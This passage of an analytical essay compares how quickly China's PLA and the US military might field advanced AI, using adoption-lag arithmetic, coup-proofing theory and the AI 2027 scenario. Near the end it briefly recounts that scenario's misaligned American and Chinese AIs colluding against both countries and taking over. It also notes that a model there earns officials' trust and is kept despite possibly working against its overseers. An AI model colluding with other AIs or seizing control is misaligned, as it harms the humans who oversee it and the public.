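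According to Lim, Joel Wuthnow thinks the disruption is temporary. He sees more danger in the late 2020s, when commanders will be better qualified but have less standing to contradict Xi if he is too optimistic about a war. *AI 2027* has both armies taking advice from superhuman AIs at around that time.

A weakened high command affects some operations more than others. In an essay published alongside Fravel's, John Culver of the Brookings Institution notes that China has many ways to punish Taiwan, short of an invasion or a full blockade, that need little coordination at the top. AI used by a single service could help in those operations even if the systems that connect the services never work.

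### Do coup-fearing regimes explain China?

In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the American political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argues that authoritarian armies with similar resources fight well or badly depending on which threat their rulers fear most. A ruler who fears a coup promotes loyal officers over able ones, limits realistic training, keeps decisions in his own hands and discourages officers from sharing information with each other. Each of these practices makes both coups and military attacks harder to organize. A ruler who worries mainly about foreign enemies can do the opposite.

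Talmadge compares North Vietnam with South Vietnam, and Iraq with Iran during their war in the 1980s. Iraq is the most useful case here because the way it ran its army changed during the war. Saddam Hussein at first ran the army to protect himself from a coup. When the war went so badly that he feared defeat more than a coup, he loosened control over some units and let them train properly, and they fought much better.

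China fits this account in some respects. In *Five Key Factors Behind Irregular Leadership Changes in the People's Liberation Army*, the Jamestown Foundation expects appointments to favor loyalty. In *Elite Fragmentation and Anxiety in the PLA*, it predicts that Xi will more closely watch even the experts he needs, such as a chief of joint staff. The services' reluctance to share data also resembles what Talmadge describes, but old and incompatible systems explain much of it, and the US military has the same problem even though US leaders don't fear a coup.

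The way China's military trains and is organized fits poorly with the idea that its ruler fears the army. A ruler who did would not have several services practice moving large forces together around Taiwan under one headquarters. He also would not have created standing joint commands or a force to connect the military's networks.

It isn't clear that Xi fears a coup at all. He removed the country's most senior general without visible resistance, which suggests either that the danger was small or that the controls work. In public, he has complained about disobedience instead. In a January 2026 speech that the Party published in October, he criticized officials because some directives "are not applied or are applied incorrectly", according to ABC Color. A leader with that worry wants his army to fight well and also to do exactly what he says. Commissars may even make large PLA exercises possible,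 because watching officers is a subtler form of control than keeping them apart.

Talmadge wrote before language models, but her theory suggests how a ruler who distrusts his officers would use AI. He would want data to flow up to him but would be wary of letting commands share it with each other, because a network that shows every headquarters where all the forces are would also help plotters. Striking a moving ship requires that sharing. But if AI made it easy to watch officers closely, the ruler could let them share more. Either outcome is possible for China, and procurement should eventually show which one is happening, based on whether the PLA asks mainly for systems that report to Beijing or for systems that connect theaters and services directly.

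### Which uses it delays and which it hastens

The table gives the likely effect of Party control on each use of AI, compared with a similar military that answered to an elected government. These are judgments, and only those in the first and last rows seem fairly reliable.

| Use of AI | Likely effect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring officers and checking their reports | Hastens | Leaders who distrust officers want it, and officers can't object |
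| Supplies and maintenance | Little | Few political risks, though false stock reports could spoil the data |
| Intelligence summaries | Hastens buying, delays honest use | Staff may avoid unwelcome answers |
| Options for senior commanders | Hastens trials, delays reliance | Leaders want help but insist that a person is responsible |
| Passing targets between services | Delays for now | Empty or temporary posts at the top, and little trust between commands |
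| Drones and air defenses that fire by themselves | Delays slightly | Party committees can approve rules in advance |
| Control of nuclear weapons | Delays, perhaps indefinitely | Neither Xi nor Washington wants to delegate it |

Target-sharing is the row most likely to change quickly. If Xi appoints a full CMC in 2027 and its members expect to keep their jobs, they could order the services to share data and punish those that refuse, and would then learn how much of the data is accurate.

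Fear of a foreign enemy could also outweigh a leader's distrust of officers or machines. It did for Saddam, but only after years of a failing war. A Chinese leader who believed the United States was months away from superintelligence might need much less persuading, but he would be relaxing control over an army whose commanders were new to their posts.

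## How much would slow or fast adoption change the scenarios' outcomes?

In November 2027, the Chinese laboratories in *AI 2027* are three months behind the American ones. The PLA's position relative to the US military also depends on how long each military takes to field a new model, which the scenario doesn't specify. Plausible guesses for those times put the PLA anywhere from slightly ahead to more than a year behind.

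### Three versions of the same race

The formula from the first section combines the capability lag, *C*, with the adoption lags of the PLA and the US military:

China's delay in fielded AI = *C* + *A*(PLA) − *A*(US).

The table keeps the scenario's three-month capability lag and tries three adoption lags for the PLA. All the adoption lags are invented.

| Case | *C* | *A*(PLA) | *A*(US) | China's delay | Same delay if AI improves five times as fast |
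|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal adoption lags | 3 | 12 | 12 | 3 months | 15 months of normal progress |
| PLA a year slower | 3 | 24 | 12 | 15 months | 75 months of normal progress |
| PLA six months faster | 3 | 6 | 12 | China ahead by 3 months | China ahead by 15 months of normal progress |

The last column shows why each month of delay matters more when AI improves faster. In *AI 2027*, AIs have made the leading American company's research on algorithms ten times as fast by June 2027. The company's computing power still grows at the usual rate, so the scenario puts overall progress at about five times normal. At that speed, a 15-month delay leaves the PLA with AI that is more than six years out of date by ordinary standards.

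How far China's military trails the US depends on the difference between their adoption lags, not on the length of those lags. If both militaries needed four years instead of one, China would still be three months behind in the first case. Evidence that the PLA is slow is of little use unless we also know how slow the Pentagon is. The length of the lags still determines whether either military fields the new AI in time, since *AI 2027* puts only nine months between the first superhuman coder and superintelligence.

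### How slow is the Pentagon?

Analysts generally think the United States leads in military AI. Military Times reports that a March 2026 study from the Modern War Institute at West Point calls the lead "commanding". But the evidence the article cites from the study is mostly about *C*, such as the 4,000 data centers in the United States compared with about 400 in China, and export controls on chips. Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University focuses on adoption. She thinks the PLA has too little real operational data, and that its centralized command culture conflicts with the decentralized decisions AI-enabled operations require.

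The war with Iran provides firmer evidence about *A*(US). The American targeting software, the Maven Smart System, included Anthropic's language model Claude until October 2026. The US government and military have used Anthropic's models since 2024, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Two anonymous sources told the Washington Post that much of the US military was using Maven with Claude every day by the time the war began on February 28, 2026, according to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). Another source said the combination had cut weeks of planning to almost nothing.

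Going from first use to daily use therefore took between 14 and 26 months, depending on when in 2024 it started. That range understates the American lag because it leaves out the time between a model's release and its first use, as well as the years spent building a system that could use the model. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* traces Maven to a project that the Pentagon launched in 2017.

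If the PLA took 14 to 26 months to reach daily use after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it would get there between March 2026 and March 2027. So the lack of confirmed routine use by late November 2026 doesn't prove that the PLA is slower than the US military.

Civilian evidence suggests that China is slower to adopt AI. Minval Politika's Russian-language summary of a *Foreign Affairs* article challenges the common view that China is better at putting AI to use. American firms use cloud computing more than twice as often as Chinese ones, and the US market for business software is about ten times as large. Chinese institutions that rushed to install DeepSeek in 2025 mostly ran it on stand-alone machines, unconnected to their other software. Small hospitals had no system for collecting the data it needed, and many still kept patient records on paper. PLA writers have described similar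 problems, though an army can give orders that a health ministry can't.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how long it takes even an experienced user to replace a model. On February 27, 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the military six months to stop using the company's products. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials fast-tracked the move to other models. The Pentagon still missed its deadline and finished in October, more than seven months after the order. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official, told the BBC that this shows such systems "are not just plug and play".

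In *AI 2027*, the leading company develops two new generations of models in the eight months after March 2027. A military that needed seven months for each replacement would never have the current one. Seven months may be too pessimistic, though, because changing suppliers during a war is probably harder than upgrading to the same supplier's next model. A PLA unit running a downloaded DeepSeek model would avoid the dispute with the developer, but it would still have to do the work of replacing the model.

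### Hacking, advice and weapons

An army doesn't have one adoption lag for everything. The ranges below are again invented, but their order follows from what each use requires.

| Use | What adoption requires | *A*(PLA) − *A*(US) | China's delay with *C* = 3 | Effect of the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | A small team, chips, a way into the target | 0 to 2 months | 3 to 5 months | Small |
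| Decision support for commanders | Connected data, trained staff, trust | 0 to 12 months | 3 to 15 months | Large |
| New weapons | Factories, test ranges, trained units | −6 to 12 months | 3 months ahead to 15 months behind | Can change who is ahead |

A PLA cyber unit could use a new model within weeks of getting it. China has also done some of the slow work in advance. Probasco and colleagues cite the Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon hacking campaigns as signs that it can already monitor American telecommunications and perhaps disrupt infrastructure. The outcome for cyberattacks therefore depends almost entirely on *C*, and a scenario that ignores the adoption lag loses little accuracy.

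Defending against cyberattacks takes far more adoption than launching them. An AI might find a thousand flaws in the PLA's software overnight, but somebody has to install each repair on every affected machine, including those on ships and isolated networks. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for AI that would detect backdoors and respond to vulnerabilities automatically, so the PLA evidently sees the need for automated defenses. A military that patches slowly could lose its networks even if its own hackers are excellent.

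The PLA's problems with data and trust would delay its adoption of AI most in decision support. It is less clear how much a gap in decision support would change the outcome of a war. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets within a month with Maven's help. By July the American commander reportedly had few targets left on his list, and Iran was still attacking US forces nearly nine months after the war began. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

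Iran had no comparable AI, so the United States had about as large an advantage in decision support as it could hope for. With that advantage, it carried out an enormous number of strikes but did not win. Speed would matter more in a war over Taiwan, because ships move and both sides would have many more targets. But a 15-month lead in AI advice probably wouldn't decide that war by itself, unless the AI were also far better at strategy than anything the United States used in Iran.

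China's nuclear weapons limit what the United States could do with any of these leads. *Situational Awareness* argues that superintelligence could remove this limit by locating submarines and mobile launchers, sabotaging them with tiny drones and intercepting any missiles that remained. China has about 620 warheads, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026), which summarizes a New York Times investigation. La Nouvelle Tribune notes that the investigation does not show that AI can already find China's missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones. A disarming strike would also require a great deal of adoption by the United States, which would have to build and deploy the sensors, drones and interceptors. Until those are in place, China could still be too dangerous to attack even if it were 15 months behind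 in every row of the table.

How fast the PLA adopts AI also matters little in the race ending of *AI 2027*, because the American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned. They make a deal with each other in 2029 against the interests of both countries, and take over the following year. A slower PLA would give the Chinese AI fewer weapons to bargain with, but both AIs would still be misaligned.

### Can factories make up for lost months?

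China could start producing weapons later and still produce more of them. Svab (2026) consulted ten defense and cybersecurity experts for *Is America Winning The AI Race?* in *The Epoch Times*, and lists China's manufacturing capacity as an advantage in quickly deploying and improving AI-powered products. The newspaper is hostile to the Chinese Communist Party, which makes this concession a little more credible, but the article doesn't quantify the advantage.

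A rough calculation shows what the advantage might be worth. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy doubles about once a year. Let *r* be China's factory output divided by America's at the same stage of the buildup, *L* China's delay in months, and *D* the doubling time. On any given date,

Chinese output ÷ American output = *r* × 2^(−*L*/*D*).

In a hypothetical example, China starts with twice the capacity of the United States (*r* = 2) and the doubling time is 12 months (*D* = 12). China then produces 68% more drones than the United States if its delay is 3 months, but 16% fewer if its delay is 15 months. The break-even point is a delay of one doubling time, or 12 months. In this example, which country has more drones depends on the guess about the PLA's adoption lag.

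Faster growth makes the factories less valuable. If output doubled every three months, a twofold advantage would make up for only a three-month delay. This is one way to understand the claim in *Situational Awareness* that rapidly multiplying robot factories would let the leader in superintelligence dominate in quantity.

The calculation also leaves out quality. A million drones could be useless against an opponent whose newer software jams or outmaneuvers them. They also need chips, China's weakest area. But China shows some sign of turning its production of today's drones into military capability. Chen Yi-fan of Tamkang University in Taiwan told Military Times that China may already have passed the United States in AI for drone swarms, partly because it has drone carriers in service. That is one academic's judgment, and neither country has used such swarms against the other.

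### Would AGI do the integration itself?

So far, the adoption lag has been treated as unaffected by AI. The best reason to doubt this is that much of adoption is ordinary intellectual work, such as reading old manuals, writing software to connect databases, correcting records and answering trainees' repeated questions. *Situational Awareness* predicts that superintelligence will amount to billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians. A thousandth of that workforce could supply several engineers for every PLA database, working day and night without defending one service's interests against another's.

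Whether using AI to speed up adoption would help China catch up depends on why the PLA is slower. Suppose the PLA needs 24 months to adopt advanced AI and the US military needs 12, and AI can do half of the American work, or 6 months' worth, ten times as fast. The American lag then falls to 6.6 months.

- If the PLA's extra year is all work of this kind, AI can speed up 18 of its 24 months. Its lag falls to 7.8 months, and China's total delay falls from 15 months to 4.2.
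- If the PLA spends its extra year waiting for things AI can't hurry, AI speeds up only 6 of the 24 months. Its lag falls to 18.6 months, and China's total delay is still 15 months.

Paper records and incompatible file formats belong in the first case. At least four things belong, wholly or partly, in the second.

Physical production can slow adoption even after superintelligence arrives. Many older ships and aircraft need new radios or sensors before they can share data. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, but robot factories don't reach a million robots a month until the end of 2028, even with AIs managing every detail. A year is extremely fast for industry, but it is longer than the capability lag.

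A missile test takes as long as the missile flies, plus the time to prepare the range and recover the debris. AI could choose more informative tests, run several at once and learn more from each. It could also replace tests with simulations, at the risk of building a wrong assumption into the weapon.

AI can't clean up classified files it isn't allowed to read. Officials may be more reluctant to give access to more capable AI, because it could do more damage. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that an American appeals court accepted in September 2026 that Anthropic was a security risk because the company trained its model and could in theory alter it through updates. (A California court had ruled for Anthropic on a separate designation in August, and Anthropic is challenging the September decision.) China's Central Military Commission will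 presumably worry about Chinese AI companies for the same reason.

An AI that argues well could win leaders' consent faster, as it does in *AI 2027*, though even there the AI spends months earning officials' trust. Chinese leaders might also hesitate because, as Sam Bresnick told Military Times, they fear losing control of data that might contradict Xi's or the Party's ideas. The PLA has publicly insisted on human commanders, as Lim documented, and abandoning that position overnight would at least be embarrassing.

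People can consent quickly in an emergency. American personnel kept using Claude in the war with Iran for months after their government ordered its removal, because they found it too useful to give up. Chinese officers in a war might likewise ignore the rules about human control.

Superhuman AI would probably remove most of the adoption lag for software that runs on existing machines and already has access to the data. It is therefore reasonable to guess that the PLA and the Pentagon would have equal lags in cyber operations and much staff work. A lag of several months would probably remain for weapons and for any system that needs another service's classified data, and the PLA's could easily be longer than the Pentagon's.

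### What a wrong estimate costs

Overestimating how fast the PLA would adopt advanced AI makes it harder to slow AI development. In *AI 2027*, the committee overseeing the leading American company votes 6–4 to keep using a model that may be working against it, after hearing that China is only two months behind. Nobody on the committee asks how long the PLA would need to make use of a Chinese lead.

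*Situational Awareness* suggests that the United States might need to pause for six months to make superintelligence safe, and warns that a two-month lead leaves no margin for this. With a three-month lead, a six-month pause would put Chinese laboratories three months ahead. If the US military took 12 months to adopt AI and the PLA took 24, the US military would still be nine months ahead in fielded AI (−3 + 24 − 12 = 9). If the PLA took only six months, China would be nine months ahead (−3 + 6 − 12 = −9). Whether the pause looks reckless therefore depends on the difference between the two militaries' adoption times, which nobody has measured. However, a slow PLA would not protect the United States if the first superintelligence could win by hacking alone, since hacking needs so little adoption.

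Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that in Washington this uncertainty only discourages slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. But when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian attributes the reluctance to slow down more to anxiety than to evidence, and thinks people mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and treat single examples as typical. These mistakes are easy to make about military AI, since most of the public evidence consists of plans, papers and requests to suppliers.

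Underestimating the PLA could be worse in a war. An American commander who expects the PLA to be 15 months behind, but faces one that is 3 months ahead, may have left aircraft in the open and ships without enough decoys, and neither problem can be fixed quickly. Probasco and colleagues recommend investing in deception, resilience and ways to defeat Chinese sensors. These would help whether the PLA adopts AI quickly or slowly, and none requires building superintelligence sooner. The danger of surprise is a good argument for preparing the forces around Taiwan, but a much weaker one for refusing to slow down AI research.

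China can make the same mistakes about the United States. The New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and found growing fear that American AI could threaten China's missiles. Two researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences wrote that AI could help the United States cut the time for a nuclear decision from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology replied that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, though it will shape the information behind them. According to La Nouvelle Tribune, the fear may make China less willing to limit its arsenal. If Chinese planners assume that *A*(US) is close to zero, they will build missiles and silos to counter capabilities that the Pentagon may need years to field.
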